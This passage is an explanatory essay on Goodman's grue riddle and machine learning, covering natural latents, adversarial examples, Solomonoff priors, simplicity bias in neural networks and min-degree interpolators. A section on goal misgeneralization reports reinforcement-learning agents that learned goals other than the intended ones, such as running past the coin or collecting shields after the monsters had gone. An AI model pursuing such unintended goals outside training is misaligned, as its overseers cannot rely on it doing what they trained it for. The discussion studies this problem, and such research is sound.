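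They also prove the converse, that only a natural latent comes with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since either trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if she can work it out from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

The results also hold approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. Suppose Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. She doesn't know the coin's bias, and every bias is equally likely at the start. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. Carol can usually guess the majority side of the first batch from the second, unless the coin is nearly fair. Her remaining uncertainty averages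 0.058 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

Temperature is a more familiar example. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same temperature, and an observer who knows it can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the detailed state of a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many kinds of learner will represent natural latents. A natural latent suits a learner with limited memory because it is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are connected. It also contains everything that the learner could work out from each part alone, which helps a learner that cannot rely on any single input.

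### A grue-like latent

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss grue, but their conditions are precise enough to test on it. Suppose people dig up and examine both stones before t. Alice's latent is whether the mine's stones are green or blue, and Bob's is whether they are grue or bleen. For these stones, Bob's latent has the same two values as Alice's under different names. The stones are independent given either latent, and either stone is enough to work out both latents, so the grue-like latent is exactly as natural as the ordinary one under these conditions.

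The theorem holds as well. Alice translates "grue" as "green" and "bleen" as "blue", and before t this translation never fails, so she and Bob could discuss emeralds for years without discovering any difference. But if Bob expects a grue mine to remain grue, he expects its stones to be blue after t, while Alice expects them to be green. The theorem allows this because it covers only observations whose probabilities the two agents already agree on. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly allow for disagreement about others.

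A few stones from after t would not necessarily break Goodman's symmetry between colour and grueness. Suppose one mine in a thousand opens after t, and each stone is labelled with its date. Two stones from the same mine then share a date as well as a colour, so they are no longer independent given colour alone. Colour and grueness each fail the mediation condition by exactly the same amount, about 0.011 bits. The exact natural latent is now colour together with date, which contains the same information as grueness together with date.

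A mine that people dig both before and after t would help. If it keeps its colour, an early stone and a late one share a colour but differ in grueness, and if it changes colour at t, the reverse is true. But to apply the two conditions to such a pair, an agent must already have probabilities for what the mine will yield after t, and the riddle is how it should get them. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide their observations into parts. We can use natural latents to determine when two agents who share their predictions can translate each other's concepts, but not which predictions to make.

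### Do different learners find the same features?

The natural-kinds view predicts that very different learners studying the same world will discover the same divisions. Wentworth and Lorell believe this largely happens. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the candidate meanings. Researchers who look inside networks find what appear to be representations of human concepts, and they can combine parts of different networks into one that works. Wentworth and Lorell also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh and colleagues, as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

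Comparisons with animals are stronger evidence than merged networks. Engineers who merge networks usually start with versions of the same trained network, so the versions may agree because of their common origin. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes research that compared activity in image-recognition networks with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. The networks and the cortex seem to recover the same kinds of features at comparable stages of processing. But engineers partly modelled these networks on the visual cortex, so some of the agreement may come from the design.

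Networks may also agree because they learn from much the same photographs and text. If nearly every photograph of a cow shows grass, networks may all learn to use grass as a sign of a cow, and their agreement would be better evidence about photographs than about cows. Even perfect agreement would not answer Goodman's question. Still, the evidence suggests that the rules networks learn are not a random selection from all the rules that fit their data. Whether networks that differ only in their random seed also learn the same goal is a separate question.

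### Features that people do not see

The most serious evidence against a shared set of kinds comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to make a network misclassify them. A change too small for people to notice made one network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Stickers made a network classify a stop sign as a yield sign. Patterned glasses led face-recognition software to identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

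Researchers first assumed that each network had learned accidental details of its own training images. If so, an image that fooled one network should not fool another. Buckner reports that adversarial images often fool other networks, including ones with different architectures and training sets, and that those networks give the same wrong labels.

A 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, which Buckner discusses at length, offered an explanation. They trained networks only on adversarial images and found that the networks classified new, natural images well. If the networks had only been responding to noise, this training should have taught them nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues also removed the features that people do not perceive from the training images. Networks trained on the altered images were harder to fool but less accurate on natural ones. The researchers concluded that the features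 people do not perceive help to predict what an image shows. Several research groups, some initially sceptical, published responses in the journal *Distill* and, according to Buckner, replicated and extended the findings.

People and networks differ only in part. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw images that looked meaningless and had to guess what label a network had given them. For most of the images, people guessed correctly at rates well above chance. In another study, altered pictures fooled people who saw them only briefly. Some of the difference may arise because the network can't distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is.

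Buckner connects these results to Goodman. People favour features that they can see, but features they can't see may also be projectible. The features that Ilyas and colleagues studied predicted the contents of images outside the networks' training data, which is the ordinary test of a projectible predicate. Buckner speculates that similar features may explain the success of AlphaFold, a deep-learning system that predicts how proteins fold. In its first entry in a major competition, it outperformed the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins.

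Nobody has yet seen an emerald on which "green" and "grue" disagree, but researchers can make altered images on which visible and invisible features disagree. On ordinary images, including those held back to test the network, both kinds of feature predict the same label. The altered images are in effect from an unseen region, and the network labels them by the invisible feature. Good results on held-out images therefore don't show that a network has learned the division its designers intended.

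Buckner warns against assuming that a useful feature must be real. It may be an *artifact*, a pattern that the method of observation creates. A lens flare in a photograph gives accurate information about where the light came from, but the flare was not in the scene. While living in Germany, Buckner had migraines with disturbed vision only when he cycled through a certain forest on sunny days. The disturbance was a perfect sign that he was there, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

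On the other hand, a feature isn't an artifact just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra kind of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot. We may need to know about those contrasts to understand why one bird chooses another as a mate. Buckner adds that what counts as an artifact can depend on the purpose. Lens flares are usually unwanted, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately put them in his *Star Trek* film.

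Both possibilities weaken the case for letting the world's kinds decide. If the invisible features are real, the world has more useful divisions than people can perceive, and a network may follow one that its designers never knew about. If the features are artifacts, networks with different designs and training data have converged on something that isn't a division in the world, so agreement between networks is poor evidence of natural kinds. The definition of a natural latent doesn't help to choose between these possibilities, because it applies whether or not people can perceive the variable.

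Buckner suggests that researchers could classify the features and trace each type to the design choices that produce it. They have already traced the checkerboard patterns in some computer-generated images to the step size in one of the network's operations. They could also check whether a feature appears under many different methods, but they would need to know which design choices to vary, because a design choice the methods share could produce the same artifact every time.

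The most convincing test of whether a pattern is real would be to intervene. Medicine for the migraine would remove the disturbance in Buckner's vision but leave the forest unchanged, so the disturbance has no influence on the forest. If chemists could use the patterns a network finds in proteins to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the patterns are real. No such experiment can distinguish green from grue before t, because dyeing an emerald blue also makes it bleen.

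## The view that simplicity decides

On the view that simplicity decides, the shorter hypothesis is the projectible one. The grue hypothesis takes longer to state in ordinary English than "all emeralds are green", because the definition of "grue" mentions a date and a second colour. Applying this rule requires only a way of measuring length, not a record of past use or knowledge of natural kinds.

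### Counting in bits

The *description length* of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to state it in a given language. In a programming language, this is the length of the shortest program that produces the hypothesis's predictions, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity and write as K. A thing can look complicated and still have a short description. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, compares three strings of zeros and ones. A very short program can produce a million zeros, and another can produce the first million binary digits of π, even though those digits seem to follow no pattern. A thousand tosses of a fair coin usually have no description shorter than the list of results.

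In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff found a way to assign probabilities to computer programs based on their length. If coin tosses determine the bits fed into a computer, a particular program of K bits comes up with probability 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves its chance. Solomonoff used these chances as a *prior*, the probabilities that a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence. To predict the next observation, the reasoner discards every program whose output conflicts with the data so far and compares the prior probabilities of the rest.

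If some program can calculate the true probabilities of the observations, Solomonoff's predictions will almost certainly approach them as the data accumulate, even if the reasoner doesn't know which program it is. The prior also seems to deal with grue. Suppose a reasoner has seen n ones in a row. Müller gives the probability that the next bit is a zero as 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. For most n, this probability is around 1/n. The hypothesis "ones up to this point, then a zero" is improbable because specifying that point takes extra bits.

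### A million to one, in either language

Suppose that in a language with a basic word for green, "all emeralds are green" takes 10 bits and "all emeralds are grue" takes 30, because the speaker has to spell out the date and both colours. Solomonoff's prior gives the green hypothesis a weight of 2^(−10) and the grue hypothesis 2^(−30). The odds in favour of green are therefore 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one.

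Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. Both hypotheses here imply that any emerald examined before t is green, so each green emerald leaves the odds unchanged. After ten thousand of them the odds are still a million to one, and the reasoner's preference for green comes entirely from the odds she started with.

In a language with a basic word for grue, the lengths are reversed. "All emeralds are grue" takes 10 bits and "all emeralds are green" takes 30, so a reasoner who speaks this language begins with odds of a million to one in favour of grue. No emerald she examines before t changes those odds either. The two reasoners have the same evidence, follow the same rule and make no arithmetic mistakes. The advice to project the shorter hypothesis therefore fails Neth's test, because people who are used to grue could repeat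 it word for word.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The usual defence is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. Let P and Q be two universal programming languages, meaning that each can express any computation. Then there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses an interpreter written in P, which is a program that runs programs written in Q. Putting the interpreter in front of a Q program for x gives a P program for x. The same works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. Because c does not depend on x, the choice of language hardly matters when x takes a billion bits to describe.

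But it can matter a great deal for emeralds. A change of language could lengthen one hypothesis by c bits and shorten its rival by c bits, so the theorem guarantees that the shorter hypothesis stays shorter only if the gap between them is more than 2c. In the example, each hypothesis changes length by 20 bits, so c is at least 20 and the gap would have to be more than 40 bits, but it is only 20. An interpreter for a real programming language can easily take thousands of bits. Across all possible languages, c has no upper limit, because anyone can design a language with a very short name for the hypothesis they prefer.

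Müller states the same problem in terms of predictions. The choice of universal machine can give the next bit almost any probability between zero and one. He adds that no machine is the correct choice, and he relates this to Goodman's riddle. A head start of 20 bits would disappear after 20 observations that were each twice as probable on the rival hypothesis, so the constant seldom matters when data that distinguish the hypotheses keep arriving, but in Goodman's riddle no observation before t distinguishes them.

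### Concepts against the grain of the world

The computer scientist Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares a grue language to a programming language that cannot multiply directly but has a built-in function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. Nothing would be impossible in this language, since

xy = (F(x, y) − F(x, 0) + y) / 2

A sensible programmer would write this definition once and never use F again. Aaronson says that grue and F go "against the grain of the world", so people who start from them have trouble describing the world.

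Aaronson may well be right, but then his reply depends on how the world is divided into kinds, not on simplicity. A grue speaker can also say that her concepts match the world's own kinds, and if she is wrong, she is wrong about the world and not about the length of any description. Aaronson accepts this, saying that the remaining problem is more about the world than about human concepts and that no purely linguistic analysis will resolve it. His reply therefore belongs with the view that the world's own kinds decide, and it has the same difficulty, which is that nobody can use evidence gathered before t to check what those kinds are after t.

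Aaronson also considers how the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis grows as learning problems get larger. The growth may be slow or explosive, but its rate hardly depends on vocabulary, since speakers who lack a word for green can define it once and then reuse it. He concludes that grue is a "small-n effect" that matters less as problems become more complicated, though he concedes that vocabulary could matter for predicting the colour of emeralds.

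This concession is larger than it looks, because the odds between two rules under a simplicity prior depend on the difference in their lengths, not on their total length. Suppose one rule takes a million bits to state, and a rival adds a 20-bit exception for the unseen region. The exception is a tiny part of the rival's description, but it makes the odds about a million to one in favor of the original rule. In another language, the original rule could be the one that needs the exception, and the odds would then favor the rival. The same may be true of two elaborate goals that differ only outside training.

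Aaronson also explains a theorem that seems to justify preferring short hypotheses without any prior. Suppose a learner chooses among H hypotheses, one of which is true, and finds one that fits m randomly drawn examples. If m is at least (1/ε) ln(H/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ this hypothesis is wrong about at most a fraction ε of further examples. When H is small, a few bits are enough to specify any one hypothesis. With 2^30 hypotheses, about 2,540 examples are enough for a 99% probability that the chosen hypothesis is right about at least 99% of further examples.

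But the theorem requires the further examples to come from the same source as the first ones. If the learner draws all her stones from those examined before t, "grue" gets the same guarantee as "green", and the guarantee holds, since "grue" is also correct for every other stone from before t. Aaronson calls the same-source assumption the theorem's most serious drawback, because scientists also want to predict things unlike anything they have seen.

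### Switch points that are hard to describe

Müller discusses a case very like grue. An observer receives one bit at a time, and every bit so far has been a one. These bits fit both the plain regularity "the bit is always one" and the grue-like regularity "the bit is one up to position N and zero afterwards", where N is a very large number with no short description.

Müller proves that, whichever universal machine supplies the prior, a regularity that a program can check and that can always continue will probably persist once it has held for long enough. The theorem covers both the plain regularity and the rival that matches it up to N but conflicts with it about the next bit. Müller answers that the theorem only describes the long run, and that the plain regularity becomes stable much sooner. The total probability of exceptions to a regularity has an upper limit, which is lower for regularities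 with shorter descriptions. He therefore expects the plain regularity to be the more probable one at N, but he argues for this informally, without a proof.

Speakers of every language must treat almost all sudden changes as very improbable, because most switch points take a long description to specify. In any language, there are fewer than 2^20 descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so fewer than 2^20 numbers can have one. A grue speaker agrees with us about every switch point except the one built into her language, where she thinks we are the ones who expect a change.

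Another of Müller's theorems shows that this exception is enough to preserve Goodman's symmetry. Müller proves that the set of all Solomonoff priors, one for each universal machine, stays the same if someone relabels the bits in a way that a program can carry out and undo, without changing their order. Exchanging zeros and ones after position N is a relabelling of this kind, and it turns the plain regularity into the grue-like one. So for every prior that favours the plain regularity at N, another favours the grue-like one just as strongly.

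Müller proposes a theory of physics in which such priors give the probabilities of what an observer will see next. He counts as predictions only results that are the same for all the machines, so the theory makes no prediction about the bit after N.

### Counting only what someone can measure

A more radical proposal is to restrict the languages in which theories can be stated. Scorzato's *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) begins with a trick that makes every theory equally short. For any theory, someone can define a quantity Ξ that equals zero exactly when all the theory's laws hold, and state the whole theory as Ξ = 0. Lewis blocked a similar trick by requiring the basic words to stand for natural properties. Scorzato instead requires every theory to list the quantities it assumes people can measure directly, and no instrument measures Ξ directly.

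He says a measurement is direct only if its result is a central value with a *convex* range of error around it, meaning a range that contains everything between any two of its points. For example, a thermometer may read 20 °C give or take a degree. A result of "within a degree of either 20 °C or 30 °C" fails this condition because its range leaves out temperatures in between.

Suppose a gemologist examines a clearly green emerald at about time t, and her clock may be off by up to an hour. In terms of colour and time, the possibilities she can't rule out form one convex region, in which the stone is green and the time is within an hour of t. In terms of grueness and time, the region splits in two, because the stone is grue if she first examined it before t and bleen if she first examined it afterwards. She could make the region convex by widening it, but it would then include a grue stone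 first examined after t, which would be blue, and she can see that the stone is green. If she narrowed it to one of the two pieces, she would be claiming to know the time more precisely than she does.

Convexity alone cannot determine which hypotheses are projectible. Scorzato points out that good theories use quantities nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and that anyone can build an absurd theory from measurable quantities by adding a long list of exceptions to a crude rule. He therefore combines convexity with length. The *epistemic complexity* of a theory is the length of its assumptions in their shortest formulation. Only logically equivalent formulations that keep the same measurable quantities with the same precision count. When two theories are equally accurate, scientists should drop the one with the greater epistemic complexity.

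Someone might object that an instrument could measure grueness directly. Scorzato replies that an instrument made from a colorimeter and a clock would give split ranges, or less accurate ones if its makers hid the split. A true grue meter would need new laws of light and a new observable quantity. Grue theorists would still need ordinary colour to describe the things that stay green after t, so their theory would contain more symbols than ours. If they said that everything changes this way, he would call the theory a mere renaming, much as Norton does a complete translation of science into grue terms.

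The asymmetry is real, but it comes from the instruments and not from convexity. If some people had meters that responded to grueness, one might show that a stone was grue at time t, give or take an hour. In our terms, the stone was green if they examined it before t and blue if they examined it afterwards, so our description would be the one that splits. We have the advantage because we own colorimeters and nobody owns a grue meter. But all the readings ever taken come from before t, when the two meters would have given matching readings for every emerald, so when we call a device a colorimeter, we are predicting what it will show after t.

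As with the chemistry of emeralds, physics supports that prediction only for someone who already projects the predicates of physics. This would not trouble Scorzato, who aims to describe how scientists choose between theories and declines to show that their choices are likely to be right. His proposal is plausible as a description, and it explains better than a bare count of bits why scientists ignore grue, but it gives a grue speaker no reason to change her mind before t.

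### Networks that favour simple functions

Researchers can test whether networks tend to learn simpler functions without settling whether simplicity shows which hypothesis the evidence supports. They can measure a function's simplicity relative to the input coding that the network's designers chose.

The early evidence comes from untrained networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. The researchers set the weights at random, recorded which function the network computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times. If all functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Some functions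 appeared many times, and all of the common ones were simple.

They measured simplicity by writing a function's 128 outputs as a string and applying a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is low for strings that repeat earlier pieces of themselves. The probability of a function f stayed below a limit of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is this estimate of complexity and a and b are constants that depend on the network. This resembles Solomonoff's prior, although the limit only prevents complex functions from being common and allows some simple ones to be rare. By extending the curve that fitted their data, the researchers estimated that the most and least likely functions differ in probability by a factor of about 10^39. The curve puts the most common function at about one draw in 89. Other measures of complexity gave similar results but did not agree exactly, and the researchers left open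 which of them best captures the regularities of the real world.

Although networks with random weights are biased toward simple functions, some other feature of these networks might have explained why trained ones generalize well. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this by varying the strength of the bias. They used networks whose units apply the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, because starting these networks from larger random weights weakens the bias. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64.

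About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly. A learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on inputs outside the training set. When the target function was simple, networks with a strong bias toward simplicity made far fewer errors than networks with a weak one. When the target was very complex, all the networks did badly. The strongly biased networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, and the weakly biased ones usually learned more complex functions.

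Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weak bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times more likely than average. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a learner with too weak a bias will nearly always find one of the many complex functions that fit the data. In the networks that generalized well, the probability of each function fell with its complexity at about the rate 2^(−K), which roughly cancelled this growth.

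They also describe the prior's role in the same terms as the emerald example. Every interpolator gives the training labels a probability of 1, so the odds between two interpolators after training are the same as their prior odds. Predictions calculated this way closely matched what networks learned through ordinary training. Anyone who holds that simplicity decides can take this as good evidence about which functions networks select, at least in small systems of this kind.

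It is weaker evidence that simplicity is a guide to truth. Mingard and colleagues note that the strongly biased network, the weakly biased network and the random learner would do equally badly when averaged over all possible target functions. The bias helps because most of the functions people want networks to learn are simple in the coding the network uses.

### A bias that depends on the design

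The preference for simplicity also varies with the design of the network. Earlier findings trace it to the ReLU, a function that many networks apply in each unit. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on these findings and introduces a method of learning a new function for the units to suit a particular task. For image classification, the best functions it found were nearly identical to the ReLU and a close relative, so the usual bias seems to be almost ideal there. On several other tasks, it found functions that favoured more complex solutions and performed better.

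*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments by Teney and another group of colleagues, in which a stronger preference for simple functions also improved results on images. Engineers can therefore change how a network behaves on inputs outside its training data without changing that data. But they need a reason to prefer one bias to another, and they cannot infer from success on images which bias suits a goal. Teney and colleagues add that "complexity" is too crude a term to describe how networks' biases differ.

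### Why the training outputs cannot settle it

Replacing the training loss with another score would not help distinguish two interpolators if the score were calculated only from their outputs on training inputs. Any such score, whether it measures accuracy, confidence or the complexity of the list of outputs, is the same for both. To tell them apart, a researcher needs other information, such as the weights, the activity inside the network or the outputs on other inputs.

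The complexity of the whole function also depends on those other outputs. In the earlier example, the network accepts or rejects stones and has training data only from before t. We can list its answers for the four kinds of stone in order, starting with the two kinds from before t.

| How the list is ordered | "Accept green" | "Accept grue" |
|---|---|---|
| Early then late; green before blue | yes, no, yes, no | yes, no, no, yes |
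| Early then late; grue before bleen | yes, no, no, yes | yes, no, yes, no |

The first two answers in every list are the training data, and they are always "yes, no", so the lists differ only after that. In the upper row, "accept green" repeats a two-word pattern and "accept grue" does not, so a compression program would favour green on longer lists built the same way. In the lower row, it would favour grue. Complexity can therefore separate the two interpolators, but which one it favours depends on how the inputs are coded. Some networks tend to prefer functions that combine few inputs at a time, and which interpolator this tendency favours also depends on the coding.

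Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with an ordered list of this kind. That does not undermine their results, because their networks received the inputs in the same coding and the measure predicted what the networks learned. The coding is part of how a network works, whereas for the two speakers it was only a choice of words.

### Are the simplest goals the ones networks learn?

The post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* applies the idea to goals. Its writers suspect that an agent will usually adopt the simplest goal that succeeds in training, meaning the one that needs the fewest weights to encode. They argue from the example of a network with only three weights. The settings that produce a goal form a surface if the goal fixes one weight, and a line if it fixes two. A search through all the settings is more likely to hit the surface than the line.

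The agent that ran past the coin seems to fit this view, since "go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The agent that kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone behaved as if its goal was "collect shields and apples", which is simpler than "collect shields while there are monsters, and collect apples". The post also describes an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first it chopped trees however few remained, and later it learned to chop only when there were more than six. If the early behaviour was the simpler one, training overcame a preference for simplicity once the rewards favoured the later behaviour.

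The writers had run no experiments on the conjecture, and their examples are weaker than they appear. "Get the coin" is about as short as "go to the end of the level" and fitted the training runs equally well, but the post compares the agent's apparent goal only with a longer one. A short goal may also require complicated behaviour. "Win at chess" takes three words, but no short list of moves achieves it, and the weights have to encode the behaviour as well as the goal. The writers mention this difference and guess that simple goals usually allow simple behaviour. One reader replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more than how much room each solution takes up.

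The number of words in a goal is the wrong measure of its simplicity for a network. An agent can reach the end of most levels by moving right, which may need very little vision, while going after the coin requires recognizing coins. If the network could already recognize coins before it was trained on these levels, it might need few extra weights for "get the coin".

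## The view that the learner's own features decide

On this view, a predicate is projectible for a learner if it fits the features in which that learner already encodes the world. Green is projectible for people because their eyes and brains respond to colour and not to grueness. A predicate may therefore be projectible for one learner and not for another, just as a goal may be simple for one network and not for another. The view avoids the main complaint against description length, which is that a speaker can choose to treat "grue" as a basic word, because people cannot choose to see grueness.

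### Quine on innate similarity

The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the view its best-known form in *Natural Kinds* (1969), which begins with a puzzle from Carl Hempel. Each black raven supports "all ravens are black". By the same reasoning, each green leaf supports "all non-black things are non-ravens", because it is neither black nor a raven. But the two generalizations are logically equivalent, so a green leaf also seems to support "all ravens are black". Quine replies that the negation of a projectible predicate need not be projectible. Non-ravens, such as leaves, shoes and planets, do not resemble one another as ravens do. He treats grue in the same way, and says that people have an "innate flair" for natural kinds.

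Quine argues that every learner needs a standard of similarity before it can learn anything. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without such a standard, every new thing would seem equally similar to the circle, and the animal could never form a habit. This exposes a gap in Goodman's account, because nobody can get into the habit of projecting "green" unless green things already seem alike.

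Quine thinks natural selection explains why the innate standard of similarity works as well as it does. Creatures whose expectations are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. But he thinks the standard changes as a child grows up, and that different standards come to serve different purposes. Science eventually replaces the innate standard with one based on theory, so a zoologist groups whales with cows rather than with the fish they look like.

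Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), a blog post on this passage, suggests, as a correction, that people inherit dispositions to form standards of similarity rather than the standards themselves. That would make people more like neural networks. An untrained network has no feature for green, but its architecture and training procedure make it more likely to form some features than others.

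### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

Quine never found a satisfactory definition of similarity. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors tried to define it geometrically, as Scholz and Vosgerau explain in *Conceptual spaces* (2025). In a *conceptual space*, each object is a point, and similar objects lie close together. The space for colour has three dimensions: saturation, brightness and hue, which runs in a circle. Psychologists can construct this space by asking people how alike various colours look and calculating the arrangement of points that best matches the answers.

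Gärdenfors proposed that a natural property must occupy a convex region of a conceptual space, the same condition that Scorzato sets for the range of error around a measurement. Green meets this condition because any shade between two greens is also green. To represent grue, the space also needs a dimension for time. The grue region then covers the greens up to t and the blues afterwards, so it splits into two pieces at t and is not convex.

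A grue speaker could reply that in a space whose dimensions are grueness and time, the grue region is in one piece and the green region splits. Gärdenfors saw the danger that people might pick a space to make their favourite properties count as natural. His answer, which resembles Quine's, is that people's dealings with the world have adapted the space to their needs, so nobody picks it, and people whose concepts didn't work would have died out.

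Scholz and Vosgerau object that this makes concepts useful to creatures like us but doesn't connect them to divisions in the world, so the test can't distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones. They propose that a concept is natural if interaction with the real world reveals it. Lewis had already dismissed "psychologistic" theories, on which facts about the mind make some properties more natural than others.

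These objections matter less if the aim is to predict what a learner will do. If Gärdenfors has described how people represent colour, he has explained why they project green, whatever the world is like. A network's designers mostly need the same kind of explanation.

### One training record and several sets of features

A small example, worked out by hand, shows how a learner's features can decide between goals that have the same training loss. As before, c stands for colour (+1 for green), t for the date (+1 before the switch) and their product g for grueness (+1 for grue). In training, t is always +1 and the target output is c.

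The learner is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The weights start at zero, and training reduces the squared error. A model trained this way ends up with the weights that have the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the data. The table gives the results for stones from after the date.

| Features | Function learned | Late green stone | Late blue stone |
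|---|---|---|---|
| c, t | c | +1 | −1 |
| g, t | g | −1 | +1 |
| One for each of the four kinds of stone | +1 for early green, −1 for early blue, 0 otherwise | 0 | 0 |
| 2c, g, t | 0.8c + 0.2g | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| ½c, g, t | 0.2c + 0.8g | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The training loss is zero in every row. With the features c and t, the model can fit the data only by giving c a weight of 1 and t a weight of 0, so it projects green. In training g equals c, so a model with the features g and t projects grue for the same reason. When each kind of stone has a separate feature, training leaves the two weights for late stones at zero, so the model makes no prediction about them.

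The last two rows give the model both colour and grueness, at different strengths. Let the features be a·c, g and t. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so the weight on a·c is always a times the weight on g. If w is the weight on g, fitting the data requires

a(aw) + w = 1, so w = 1/(a² + 1)

For a late green stone, c is +1 and g is −1, so the output is

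a(aw) − w = (a² − 1)/(a² + 1)

The output is 0.6 when a is 2, 0 when a is 1, and −0.6 when a is ½. The model projects green if colour is the stronger feature and grue if grueness is.

Convexity can't explain this result. In a space with the three features as axes, the four kinds of stone are the corners of a tetrahedron, where an edge connects every two corners. No third kind of stone therefore lies between two green stones or between two grue ones, so both predicates pass Gärdenfors's test, whatever the value of a.

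Quine's idea that similar things lie close together does explain whether the model accepts a late green stone. We can measure how similar two stones are by multiplying their values on each feature and adding the products. A late green stone's similarity to an early green one is a² − 2, and its similarity to an early blue one is −a². When a is 2, these similarities are 2 and −4, and when a is ½, they are −1.75 and −0.25. The model accepts the late green stone exactly when it is more similar to early green stones than to early blue ones, much as Quine's animal responds to whatever is most like the red circle.

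A *feature basis* is therefore more than a list of features. It also includes how strongly the learner represents each of them.

### The min-degree interpolator

In the example the features were fixed by hand. Abbe and colleagues studied which interpolators networks learn when every input is +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products of inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient. The *degree* of a product is the number of inputs in it. The majority vote of three people, for example, is

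½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)

which contains three products of degree 1 and one of degree 3.

Abbe and colleagues compare two functions by summing the squared coefficients at each degree. They prefer the function with the smaller sum at the highest degree, and if the sums are equal, they move down to the next degree. The *min-degree interpolator* is the interpolator preferred to all others, and there is always exactly one. For the stones, c has degree 1 and ct has degree 2, so the min-degree interpolator is "accept green". If the inputs are g and t, it is "accept grue".

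In the earlier case, where the first two voters never both vote no in training, the min-degree interpolator is

½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)

This function gives the correct result for every combination of votes in training. If the first two then vote no and the third votes yes, it gives +1, so the lone yes vote wins.

Abbe and colleagues proved that some simple networks learn the min-degree interpolator. Their most general proof is for a *random features model*, a network with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random initial values. Training adjusts only the weights that combine the hidden units' outputs, which start at zero. If the target function depends on only a few of the inputs, the network's function approaches the min-degree interpolator as the number of hidden units goes to infinity and the number of inputs then becomes large.

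The reason is the same as in the example with the stones. With d inputs, a random unit contains a product of k inputs with a squared strength of about 1/dᵏ. Products of many inputs are therefore weak, and using them takes large weights. With 15 inputs, a single input is about 15 times stronger than a product of two, in squared strength. Setting a² to 15 in the earlier formula gives an output of 14/16, or 0.875, for a late green stone.

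The proof also depends on the activation function, the function each hidden unit applies. If the units square their inputs, single inputs are no stronger than products of two, and the preference for degree 1 over degree 2 disappears. With the ReLU, the preference remains but is weaker.

The other proofs cover diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, and fully connected linear networks with two layers. Here the wanted function is linear and one input, t, never varies in training. Suppose the network has to output c + ½. It could store the ½ as a constant, or as ½t, which would become −½ after the date. If the starting weights are small enough, training stores nearly all of the ½ as a constant. In the two-layer case, the proof also requires the output layer to start with larger weights than the first layer.

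Nobody has proved this for Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, so Abbe and colleagues tested them. They gave a Transformer 15 inputs, trained it on every combination outside the unseen region, and averaged the results of ten runs. They used three target functions:

- x₀x₁ − 1.25x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂x₀, trained only where x₀x₁x₂ is +1. The Transformer learned something very close to x₂ − 1.25x₀ + 1.5x₁.
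- x₀x₁, trained without the cases in which both are −1. It learned something very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1.
- The sum of the fifteen products of three neighbouring inputs, arranged in a circle, trained without the cases in which the first three are all −1. The target treats every position alike and its min-degree interpolator does not, but the Transformer still learned a close match to the min-degree interpolator.

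The experiment with the first function is the closest to grue. In training, x₀x₁ always equals x₂, just as ct always equals c for the stones. In the unseen region, each product is the negative of the input that replaced it, so the function the Transformer learned is close to the negative of the target on every unseen input. A preference for low degree gives designers the function they want only if that function has a low degree in the inputs they chose.

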